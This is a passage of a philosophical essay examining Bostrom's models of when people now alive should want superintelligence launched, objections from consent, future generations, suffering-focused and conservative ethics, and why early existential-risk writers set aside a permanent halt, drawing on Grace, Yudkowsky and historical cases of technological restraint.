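His simplest model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence at once or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With x as the chance of failure, launching increases life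 expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

Bostrom admits in the discussion under his online version that he picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. A larger figure would barely change the tolerable risk, which is already close to 100 per cent, but a much smaller one would lower it considerably. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the tolerable risk would fall to 33 per cent.

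The model can also allow for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then increases quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the tolerable risk rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent. Quality matters more when the gain in years is small. With only 20 extra years, doubling the quality of life raises the tolerable risk from 33 to 67 per cent.

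### When people now alive should want a launch

In practice people could also launch later, when research has made superintelligence safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and research reduces it at a continuous rate r. The launch date that gives existing people the longest life expectancy is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. Here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. Dividing m₀ + r (0.130) by m₀ − m₁ (0.0243) gives about 5.37. For an initial risk of 50 per cent, one multiplies this by 0.5 to get 2.68, takes the natural logarithm, 0.987, and divides by r, which gives a wait of about 9.4 years. An initial risk of 20 per cent gives a wait of only about eight months.

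In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. Someone who starts from 50 per cent therefore accepts roughly a one in five chance of dying during the wait and then, if still alive, nearly the same chance of dying in the launch.

For humanity as a whole, the earlier calculation, which assumed similarly fast research, favoured launching after thirty years, when the risk would have fallen from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent. The results differ because an average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, while that calculation put humanity's yearly risk at 0.1 per cent. Binder (2021) concluded more generally in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that people who care about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should.

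As long as death rates and the pace of research stay the same, the launch is due when the risk falls to 18.6 per cent, and each year of research brings the risk closer to that level. One commenter overlooked this progress and suspected that the launch would never come. The commenter argued that if the model gives a wait of three years today, it will give three years again next year, since it always counts only the people then living.

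In the model, never launching is the best choice only if the initial risk is above 97 per cent and research makes no progress. At a 99 per cent risk, for example, launching gives an average of 14 years of life, compared with 40 without it. If research reduces the risk by even 0.1 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 58 years and then launch, which is little comfort to most people now alive but isn't permanent relinquishment.

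Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that every year of life counts equally. He considers a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a doubling of the quality of life after a launch, and moderate risk aversion, which means that additional years are worth less to someone who already has many. He points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. The waits below are his, for research that reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year. The last column follows from the same assumptions if research makes no progress.

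| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% | Without progress, never launching is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 72% |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 61% |

Discounting changes the waits by only a few years, but it greatly lowers the risk at which a permanent halt becomes the best choice. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice as much discounted life, compared with 35 times as much life without discounting. It is a separate question whether people should discount their own lives at this rate, which means caring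 less than a third as much about a year of life forty years from now as about this year.

Discounting can also produce very long waits. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 142 years. Under the model's constant death rate, about 3 per cent of people alive today would live to see the launch, though in reality none would. On a view that counts only their interests, such a wait is effectively permanent relinquishment.

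More elaborate versions let the pace of research vary. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly. The best pause therefore often comes then and lasts a few months to a few years.

### How much the living would lose

Greaves's test counts a loss as an existential catastrophe if it reaches a threshold, which can be set at 90 or 50 per cent. Suppose that without a ban people would launch superintelligence at the best time, and that the risk from launching starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. If all years count equally, present people can expect about 1,120 years of life each without a ban and 40 with a permanent one. That loss of 96 per cent is a catastrophe on both thresholds. With a 3 per cent discount rate the loss is about 31 per cent, which meets neither. If life after a launch is also twice as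 good, the discounted loss is 65 per cent, which meets only the 50 per cent threshold.

A permanent halt may well be a catastrophe even if the unborn don't count, but this depends on how much people value years in the remote future and on whether the remedies arrive.

The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) argued in *The Makropulos Case* that such a long life would not be worth having. He discussed a character from a play by Karel Čapek who has lived for 342 years and is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. Williams thought that anyone with a recognisable human character would eventually run out of reasons to go on. If he was right, most of the 1,400 years are worth little. But people with a cure for ageing could presumably still choose when to die, so his argument reduces the value of the cure without showing that it would be bad for them.

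Bostrom considers a related idea, that a person is like a cup that about seventy years of life will fill. On this view, the old would lose very little under a permanent ban and the young would lose only if they died early, though all of them would still forgo any improvement in the quality of life. He thinks the idea confuses age with the illness and loneliness that usually come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to live, even in poor health, but weaker evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

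The loss would also depend on a person's age and health. Someone who is old or seriously ill loses the chance of a cure with even a short delay, while a healthy twenty-year-old could wait for decades. A permanent ban is a loss to both, but only the young person has much reason to prefer a long pause to a permanent ban. Bostrom adds that if policy should give extra weight to the worst off, that favours an earlier launch.

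### Consent, and a bargain that kills 97 per cent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only existing people, and counts their well-being instead of what they want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would find the question absurd. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom does not mention consent.

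He also suspects Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom does make the modest claim in his online replies, where he writes that the person-affecting stance may be one component of a more plausible view, but that he would not argue that it is correct. It is normal for philosophers to work out what follows from a theory they don't fully accept. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only from one point of view, so readers could understandably take it as advice.

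Bostrom replies to the objection about consent that a patient may have the final say and still want somebody to analyse the options. That is true, but a patient consents to an operation on her own body, while the people who launched superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. A ban also binds people who never agreed to it, such as a dying man who would gladly accept a 20 per cent risk. But the ban leaves him with the life he would have had anyway, while a failed launch would kill people who had refused the risk. A lack of consent therefore seems a stronger objection to launching than to a ban, although the ban still harms him.

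Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, and another commenter found a disturbing implication in this. Suppose that somebody could give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. The average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people would otherwise have, so the simplest model favours doing this just as it favours taking a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. The commenter adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the risk to everyone is worse, because killing 97 per cent of people leaves survivors who can have children.

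Bostrom answers that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that the risk is acceptable. He also thinks that killing a random group of people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that some egalitarians would object to the inequality between survivors and victims. These are good reasons to reject the massacre, but if we accept them, adding up years of life no longer settles what people may do to each other, including whether they may go ahead with the launch. The commenter points out that the later models have similar implications at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch under these models is when it is still 32 per cent.

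The objection counts against gambling with other people's lives, but it doesn't show that a permanent halt is good for anyone. A person could accept the objection entirely and still think that going without the cures is a terrible loss.

### Children, and the survival of the world

People care about things besides their own lifespans. In the discussion under Bostrom's post, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit mentions wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world one understands. Existing people have these wishes, so a person-affecting view can count them.

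Bostrom considers love for relatives in the paper. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for her sake, and he thinks these wishes may roughly cancel out. He also suggests that AI could help people understand their world, much of which is already mysterious to them. The wish for the world to go on is harder to offset in this way, and Bostrom leaves it to an analysis of existential risk that he sets aside.

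It could make a large difference. One commenter reprogrammed the simplest timing model so that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and research that reduces it by 10 per cent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,008 years, so it isn't much of a sacrifice. If they would give up half, every case in which research made progress called for a wait of at least 28 years. (The same commenter noticed an error in Bostrom's published results. For a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the wait should be about 31 years instead of 14, as his own formula confirms.)

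Commenters disagreed about whether people care this much. One pointed to falling birth rates and to politics that mostly concerns the living. Another proposed asking politicians to imagine that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily, and expected nearly all of them to call this a catastrophe. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler used a very similar case in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) to argue that much of what we do would lose its point if we knew nobody would come after us.

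I find no conflict between that conviction and a permanent halt.

The ten billion people have children and grandchildren, and their world lasts as long as any other in which people stay on Earth. Someone who wants humanity to continue therefore has a reason to avoid a dangerous launch of superintelligence, but no reason yet to think never launching it is a disaster.

### Other ways to live longer

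Several commenters objected that superintelligence is not the only hope for a longer life. They mentioned research on ageing, people with enhanced intelligence who might do that research better, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later.

In the simplest model, the tolerable risk would fall from 97 to 86 per cent if ordinary medicine could give people another 200 years, and to 50 per cent if it could give them 700. At 1,400 years, a permanent halt would not shorten anyone's life, though people's lives might still be worse than they would have been with superintelligence.

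Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, though in his replies he describes progress on longevity as slow so far and notes that hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics. The missing estimate seems to be a gap, because the loss to present people from a permanent ban depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence.

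### The view that the 2026 paper leaves out

These models leave out the impersonal view, so in them human extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. A short wait that is best for these people may therefore be far too short for humanity as a whole.

At moderate levels of risk, both views rank a permanent halt below a launch at some suitable time, though they disagree about delay. Someone who gives weight to both might favour a pause of a decade or two and would still have reason to oppose a permanent ban.

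Even on the impersonal view, it matters what would replace humanity. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts AI with an asteroid that wipes out humanity and any civilisation that might have followed. Machines that replaced humanity could build a civilisation of their own. If their lives had value, a utilitarian would have to count it, and a failed launch would look less bad compared with a permanent halt. But nobody knows whether such machines would be conscious, or whether their lives would be good.

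### Views that give priority to suffering

All the models assume that the worst outcome of a launch is death. One commenter objected that a few powerful people might control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Such outcomes matter most on suffering-focused views, which hold that preventing suffering is more important than creating happiness. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argue in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that futures with suffering on a cosmic scale deserve far more attention. Brian Tomasik, in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks that settling space would probably multiply suffering, for example by spreading wild animals to other planets or by running simulations of minds in pain.

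On the strictest version, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. If a spacefaring civilisation had 10⁵² lives and one in a million was miserable, 10⁴⁶ lives would be miserable, far more than all the lives in the contented world. A permanent halt would then be good, and perhaps the best thing people could realistically do. On a milder version, where a miserable life counts ten times as much as a happy one, the same civilisation would still be overwhelmingly good and the halt would be a great loss.

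The philosopher R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that the strict version seems to favour painlessly killing everyone, since the dead don't suffer. By that standard, the contented world is better than a galaxy with some misery in it but worse than an empty Earth. Most suffering-focused writers reject the conclusion, often because they hold other moral principles too.

A halt would also leave existing kinds of suffering in place. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, argued in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that biotechnology should eventually abolish suffering in all sentient life. Someone who shares this hope would regret a halt that prevented it. But Pearce proposed using mainly genetic engineering and drugs, which a world without superintelligence could still develop.

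### Lenman on when humanity ends

The philosopher James Lenman asked in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) why it should matter whether humanity dies out later rather than sooner. He could find no good reason from an impersonal, timeless point of view, particularly if it doesn't matter how many human beings there are. He also did not think human history has a natural narrative shape, like a novel's, that an early end would cut short. He thought we can care about our own children and the fate of things we love, but only from the standpoint of our own generation.

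Lenman was writing about extinction, but his argument removes two of the main reasons for calling a permanent halt a catastrophe. On his view, lives that never begin are no loss, and humanity has no story to leave unfinished. A permanent halt is therefore roughly neutral from the timeless point of view. It may still be bad from the standpoint of the present generation, who would lose whatever cures superintelligence might have brought.

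His conclusion will not persuade anyone who thinks that a good life adds something to the world whenever it is lived. It also has little bearing on the quality of people's lives, since someone might agree that it doesn't matter how long humanity lasts and still regret that the people who do live never have the best lives available.

### Adams and a shared human project

In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), a discussion of Derek Parfit's work, Robert Adams proposed another reason to care about the future, one that doesn't require adding up possible lives. He described the future of humanity as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects" that people share and to which they owe some loyalty. It includes the search for a more just and peaceful society, the pursuit of knowledge, artistic traditions, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren.

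In a 2013 paper, Bostrom quotes Adams with approval and infers that Adams's view gives us a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophes, which would end the project or drastically limit its development. This is clearly right about extinction, but less clearly so about the ten billion, who can still pursue justice, write music and raise children. They lose some of the search for knowledge, which Adams thought might be endless but which levels off in their world.

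On this view a permanent halt is a loss, but probably not a catastrophe. Adams also cared about continuity between the human past and future, and superintelligence might threaten it. If machines answered every scientific question within a few years, people would have the knowledge, but they would no longer be the ones discovering it.

### Keeping humanity as it is

On conservative views of value, a halt would also preserve something valuable. G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. Someone who loves an old college, for example, doesn't want to exchange it for a better one. If human life as we know it is valuable in this way, the superiority of posthuman life would not be enough to justify the exchange.

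Nicholas Agar reaches a similar conclusion in *Humanity's End* (2010), a reply to Bostrom and Kurzweil among others. He thinks some experiences and ways of life have a value for humans that they might not have for posthumans, so people can reasonably reject radical enhancement even if posthumans would enjoy it. The bioethicist Leon Kass went further in *L'Chaim and Its Limits* (2001), arguing that mortality itself gives human life much of its seriousness and beauty.

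For Kass, the 1,400 years are part of what is wrong with the offer, and a permanent halt that prevented them would be good. For Agar, a halt would be good insofar as it prevented radical enhancement, but a loss insofar as it held back ordinary medicine. Cohen's principle is less decisive, because he wanted to conserve valuable things, and few people value diseases such as Alzheimer's. It supports a halt only if superintelligence would eliminate much of what people cherish along with the diseases.

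More people hold these views than the philosophical literature might suggest. A commenter on Bostrom's post observed that many people, religious and otherwise, distrust the pursuit of immortality and might dislike a transformed world almost as much as the end of humanity. Yet a ban on superintelligence alone would not satisfy them, since people could still transform themselves gradually through genetics and medicine. To keep humanity as it is, a society would have to give up those technologies too, and each generation would have to want this.

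## Which strategies were left out, and why

Some of these views of value would count a permanent halt as a modest loss, and a few would count it as a gain, so the founders of the study of existential risk arguably had reason to discuss it as a policy. Bostrom ended his 2002 paper with several pages of recommendations, but in them he neither proposed nor rejected a decision never to build superintelligence.

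### What Bostrom recommended in 2002

Most of the recommendations are about getting through a dangerous period. Bostrom asks for more research on existential risks, international arrangements to share the cost of reducing them, and safeguards such as asteroid surveys and rehearsals of emergency quarantine.

Bostrom is most forceful about nanotechnology. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of structures with atomic precision. Designs for destructive replicators may already be on the internet, a defence against them is much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom wants nations to limit the uses of assemblers, though not necessarily ban them, until reliable defences are in place, and to monitor compliance thoroughly. If a nation refused to join and persuasion failed, the others would have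 to threaten or use force. He regards a decision to go ahead without adequate regulation as an act of aggression, riskier for the rest of the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He says the attackers should do no more than necessary, and might compensate the country's people afterwards.

Bostrom's more general proposal is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In biotechnology, for example, governments would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons as much as possible, so that defences arrive first. In 2002 he used this principle to support his call for an early superintelligence, which he expected to shorten the period in which people had dangerous replicators but no defence. The same principle could easily have supported slower work on AI.

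He was willing to consider temporary limits, delay and even war, and by 2003 he would accept a delay of millions of years for the sake of safety. But he did not consider a final decision not to build superintelligence, a lasting future with only narrow AI (systems that do particular jobs, such as reading X-rays), or a plateau that people accept because, on reflection, they prefer it. The plateaus in the 2002 paper come from fanatical governments or from societies that get stuck.

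Bostrom's writings contain four possible reasons for these omissions. Profitable technologies may be too hard to stop, superintelligence may be inevitable, standing still may be dangerous, and never building it is an existential catastrophe by definition. These reasons rest on different assumptions and don't all rule out the same strategies.

### Profitable technologies and leaky bans

In the policy section itself, Bostrom gives feasibility as the reason. He thinks preventing the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, at least when there are many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. Nobody could completely enforce a ban under those conditions. Some violations are tolerable for a ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation could be fatal for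 a ban on replicators that survive in the wild. He concludes that the difficulty of enforcement "restricts the set of feasible policies from which we can choose".

If Bostrom was right that all three options are infeasible, that alone would justify excluding them, whatever their value. But the conditions he lists can change, and he recommended changing some of them. He wanted better surveillance partly because it would help governments enforce regulations, and he hoped for an international security system that could prevent arms races. The coalition he imagined against the misuse of assemblers does to unwilling nations much of what a ban on superintelligence would require. The main difference is that the coalition only has to last until the defences are ready, while a permanent ban has to last forever.

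It is also uncertain whether AI is among the hardest technologies to stop. In 2002, it was reasonable to imagine a small laboratory creating a superintelligence on ordinary computers. Training the most capable models now takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which makes it more like enriching uranium than growing bacteria.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been working on making superintelligence safe, generalized the feasibility argument. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sorts strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one well-funded team, a majoritarian strategy needs most people, and a unanimous strategy fails if anybody defects. Yudkowsky thought that halting or relinquishing a technology tends to require unanimity, which he considered impossible. He observed that raising a hundred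 million dollars, though not easy, is vastly easier than bringing about a global political change. He also thought that the first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence might determine everything that followed, so he concentrated on getting that one right.

Yudkowsky came close to discussing the narrow-AI option when he considered machines that choose not to improve themselves beyond a fixed point. He argued that such machines would make no difference unless they could defeat machines without such a limit or prevent people from building them. Otherwise, people would keep building machines until one became a superintelligence, which might be good or bad for humanity.

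This is a good objection to relying on individual developers to restrain themselves. But a ban needs everyone to comply only if someone who ignores it could succeed alone. If the work takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, a few governments could stop nearly everyone. Bostrom was more cautious in 2013, writing that giving up dangerous research "may require that all states join the effort". That is still very demanding, but there are far fewer states than people, and inspectors can easily locate them.

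### Whether superintelligence is inevitable

Bostrom's second reason, given in half a sentence of the 2002 paper, is that we will have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what". Taken literally, this contradicts the rest of the paper, in which humanity might go extinct first or a world government might end technological progress for good. He presumably meant that people will build superintelligence if civilisation survives and continues to develop.

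Understood this way, whether superintelligence is inevitable depends partly on whether anyone can stop it. If nobody can stop a profitable technology, one would expect it to be built given enough time. Inevitability is also a forecast of what people will do, so it is an odd reason for them not to consider doing otherwise. One country can reasonably take other countries' behaviour as given, but Bostrom was writing about what would be best for humanity as a whole, which can't treat its own behaviour that way.

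In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) stated the idea more carefully as the technological completion conjecture: unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If they neglect one line of research, they may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult ever to develop, or people might never develop one that they could have. He also notes that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it.

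The conjecture counts most against a lasting future with only narrow AI. Most research continues in such a world, so if the conjecture is true, people will eventually be able to build superintelligence. The conjecture applies only while research continues, so this conclusion would not hold for a society that gave up research altogether. Someone who accepts the conjecture therefore has to choose between eventually gaining the ability to build superintelligence and giving up nearly all technological progress, which is a far less attractive form of relinquishment.

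But Bostrom's explanations mostly concern research that people neglect rather than research that is banned. The conjecture does show why a ban would get harder to enforce. Suppose that building superintelligence would cost a trillion dollars today and that the cost halves every five years. After a century, it would cost about a million dollars. These figures are invented, but if the cost keeps falling, inspectors will have to search smaller and smaller buildings, or the ban will have to extend to other technologies, covering more and more ordinary work on chips and software.

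The conjecture appears again in chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which also describes how scientists respond when a policymaker proposes to cut funding for dangerous research. They object that the cut would be futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology regardless. Katja Grace quotes the passage in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) and takes Bostrom to be rejecting this objection. Her reading seems consistent with the rest of his work. The timing of a technology can matter a great deal even if its development is inevitable, and differential technological development would make no sense if it didn't.

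### Whether people could agree to a plateau

In the same 2009 paper, Bostrom considers whether humanity might decide to stop at a certain level of technology, and gives four difficulties. Enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, despite seemingly inexorable innovation. Their decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. And the means of achieving this, such as mind control or intensive surveillance, must not change human life so much that the result counts as posthuman.

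Bostrom offers these difficulties as reasons to think that a plateau is unlikely, and doesn't discuss whether it would be a reasonable choice. How serious they are also depends on the kind of plateau. If people agreed to stop because they were content, nobody would need mind control, so the fourth difficulty would be less serious. But the third would be greater, since people would be free to change their minds. A tyranny could last longer, but it might need the technologies that Bostrom thinks would transform human life.

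A shorter Bostrom article from the same year, also titled *The Future of Humanity*, weakens the second difficulty. In the past, a country that stopped growing would eventually fall behind others, which could then invade it or force it to reform. Bostrom suggests that humanity may one day live under a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-maker at the top. No outside competitor could punish a singleton for standing still. In 2013 he thought the long historical trend towards political integration seemed to point towards a singleton, so by his own account a worldwide decision to stop could become more feasible over time.

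### A rocket in mid-air

In a passage on sustainability in his 2013 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air to argue that standing still is unsafe. The rocket could last a long time on its launch pad or in space, but not hovering in between. He argues that humanity should likewise look for a safe trajectory instead of trying to make its present condition last.

This analogy can't explain what he left out eleven years earlier, unless he already had something like it in mind. It also doesn't rule out a world with only narrow AI, unless superintelligence is the only thing that can reduce the risk of disaster. Humanity's fuel in the analogy is presumably the luck it needs each year to avoid a disaster. If the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, hovering would be a bad plan in the long run. But a world with only narrow AI could keep improving its vaccines, asteroid defences and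 politics. If the risk started at the same level and halved every century, that world's chance of avoiding disaster indefinitely would be about 82 per cent.

Just before the rocket, Bostrom describes invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls have been good so far, but one might be black, a discovery that makes it easy to cause enormous destruction and that we can't defend against. In this picture the danger comes from continuing to invent, and a civilisation that stopped would draw no more balls. The rocket and the urn therefore suggest opposite policies. Bostrom's own conclusion lies between them, since he admits that nobody knows the safest path. That uncertainty is a reason to take care over when and how to build superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the safest path must include building it.

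### The definition as a second reason

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines what a civilisation could do if the urn contained a black ball. One of the four responses it considers is to restrict technological development. Bostrom calls this "exceedingly unpromising" in its general form because it would require nearly all inventive activity in the world to stop, which he thinks is hardly realistic. He adds that if it could be done, it would do enough harm to be an existential catastrophe in itself, namely permanent stagnation.

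Here the definition is a second reason, in case the first fails. Under maxipok, it would be enough by itself to reject a permanent halt, but not to reject trying for a long temporary one.

Bostrom thinks people should give up some dangerous lines of research. His example is laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. He can't see how slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for this, and would prefer enrichment to become harder and more expensive. He doesn't say whether superintelligence is also something people should give up. A ban on it would be much narrower than an end to all invention, but people would be giving up something far more important than cheaper enrichment. Whether this would be a sensible restriction or a catastrophe depends on his 2013 definition, or on some other view about how much superintelligence is worth.

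The rest of the paper considers policing and global governance strong enough to protect a vulnerable world. In one scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that sends encrypted recordings to computers for analysis. Bostrom emphasises that he leaves out most of the arguments against such measures. A world that adopted them could enforce a ban on superintelligence much more easily than the world of 2002, so the feasibility argument would lose most of its force. The case against a permanent ban would then have to rest on the definition, or on the claim that standing still is unsafe.

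### Technologies that people have held back

The feasibility argument includes a historical claim that can be checked. Grace lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but have been developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have been, because of concerns about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, gene drives and much medical research. She drew part of it from a spreadsheet that Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, compiled for *Paths Untaken*, his work on technological restraint. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than many people think.

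One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, the bacterium that causes strep throat and rheumatic fever. In a small trial in the 1960s, some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever. The US Food and Drug Administration then prohibited human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year, or roughly 15 million over thirty years. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented. The case shows that one cautious regulator can hold back an important technology for decades. But the prohibition did end, and the vaccine was less attractive to companies than the number of deaths suggests, because most of the people who die from these infections live in poor countries.

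Countries have shown broader restraint in altering human heredity. Grace notes that they have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, despite having no explicit agreement, even though she thinks these technologies could make a country more competitive. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Such restraint is strong evidence that countries with very different cultures can arrive at similar limits. He's case also shows that a ban can survive a violation, but only because the violation was small. Two edited children don't endanger anyone else, whereas one unauthorised superintelligence might endanger everyone.

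The history of the atomic bomb is less encouraging. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish research that could help Germany build a bomb. Some sent papers to journals to establish that they had been first, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Szilard also suggested paying scientists to keep their results secret. But the same fear of Germany also led scientists to build the weapon. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, and the United States eventually built the bomb as fast as it could. The Soviet Union tested one four years after the war, and Bostrom writes that it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Later efforts did more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but slowing the spread of superintelligence would help little if the first one to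 exist decides what happens to everyone.

Technologies can also develop slowly when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but according to Grace nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Around 1930, bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. If a discovery this valuable could be neglected for eleven years, demand alone doesn't drive development as quickly as the feasibility argument suggests.

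These cases are strong evidence that people can slow a valuable technology, but much weaker evidence against Bostrom's claim that nobody can prevent its development altogether. None of the bans is even a century old, and a list of technologies that people have held back leaves out those they failed to hold back. Few of these technologies were as profitable as intelligent machines could be. The cases are fairly good evidence that people can delay a technology for decades, but almost no evidence about whether they could do so for ten thousand years.

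### Whether rivals would keep to a ban

A ban may also hold because the technology is too dangerous to want. Grace shows this with simple games. In an ordinary arms race, each of two players can spend one unit on weapons, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is then always the better choice. Now suppose that if either player builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which both lose ten units, and that otherwise the arms race goes on as before. Each player then does best to build if the other builds and hold back if the other holds back.

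Grace's assumptions also yield the thresholds. With p as the chance of disaster, a player whose rival holds back can expect

9 − 20p from building, and 0 from holding back,

so building pays only if p is below 45 per cent. If the rival builds, then building pays as long as p is below 90 per cent. Between these figures, an agreement to hold back can last without a world government, provided that each side can see what the other is doing.

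The 45 per cent figure isn't very reassuring, because Grace reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at only 5 to 10 per cent. But in her game a disaster is no worse for a player than losing to a rival. If it is ten times as bad, the lower threshold falls to about 8 per cent, which is within the researchers' range. Whether states are in an arms race therefore depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is and how much worse they think extinction would be than defeat.

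The same calculation suggests that such an agreement is unlikely to be permanent. If research continues during the ban and reduces the danger, p will eventually fall below the threshold, and each side will again have a reason to build.

### Why AI safety researchers dismissed slowing down

In Grace's experience, people who feared extinction from AI had long dismissed or ignored the idea of actively slowing AI down, though they often avoided speeding it up. She makes this point partly through satire, in which some people propose to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, work on it for fifteen years and give up. When someone asks whether they should try to stop the dangerous machine instead, they reply that this would involve coordinating a lot of people, and they aren't delusional. Grace cautions that she has seen only part of a large community.

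Grace lists ten arguments she had encountered against slowing down, three of which she credits to a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Most are practical: less careful countries or companies would win the race, nobody can coordinate the whole world, a campaign would offend friends at AI companies, regulators would make the wrong rules, and the effort might gain only a few years. Only one of the ten is about never building powerful AI. It is the question of whether people are supposed to do without it until the sun swallows the Earth. Another is Bostrom's argument from 2002 that advanced AI would reduce other risks. Grace had not heard it recently, but she quotes Nick Beckstead, who found in 2015 that, on a simple reading of some survey results, faster progress in AI could easily reduce the world's exposure to the most extreme catastrophes.

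Grace also describes motives that people were less ready to defend. Some hoped to live long enough to benefit from superintelligence. Others disliked being on the same side as the Luddites, or immediately associated slowing down with sabotage and terrorism. She suspects people have a bad habit of treating any limited effect as no effect, so that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". This may be how an argument against permanent bans came to discourage temporary ones. Bostrom had argued that nobody could make a ban completely effective, and people could easily conclude from this that an imperfect ban isn't worth having.

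Her testimony is evidence about one group of people, whose minds she was trying to change. But even she hardly discusses giving up superintelligence for good. She allows that a halt until safety is certain might permanently end some systems, if they turned out to be intrinsically unsafe. She also suggests that applying present kinds of AI to medicine could do a lot for longevity, which is one attraction of a future with only narrow AI, but she offers this as consolation for people who would have to wait.

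### How far the definition is responsible

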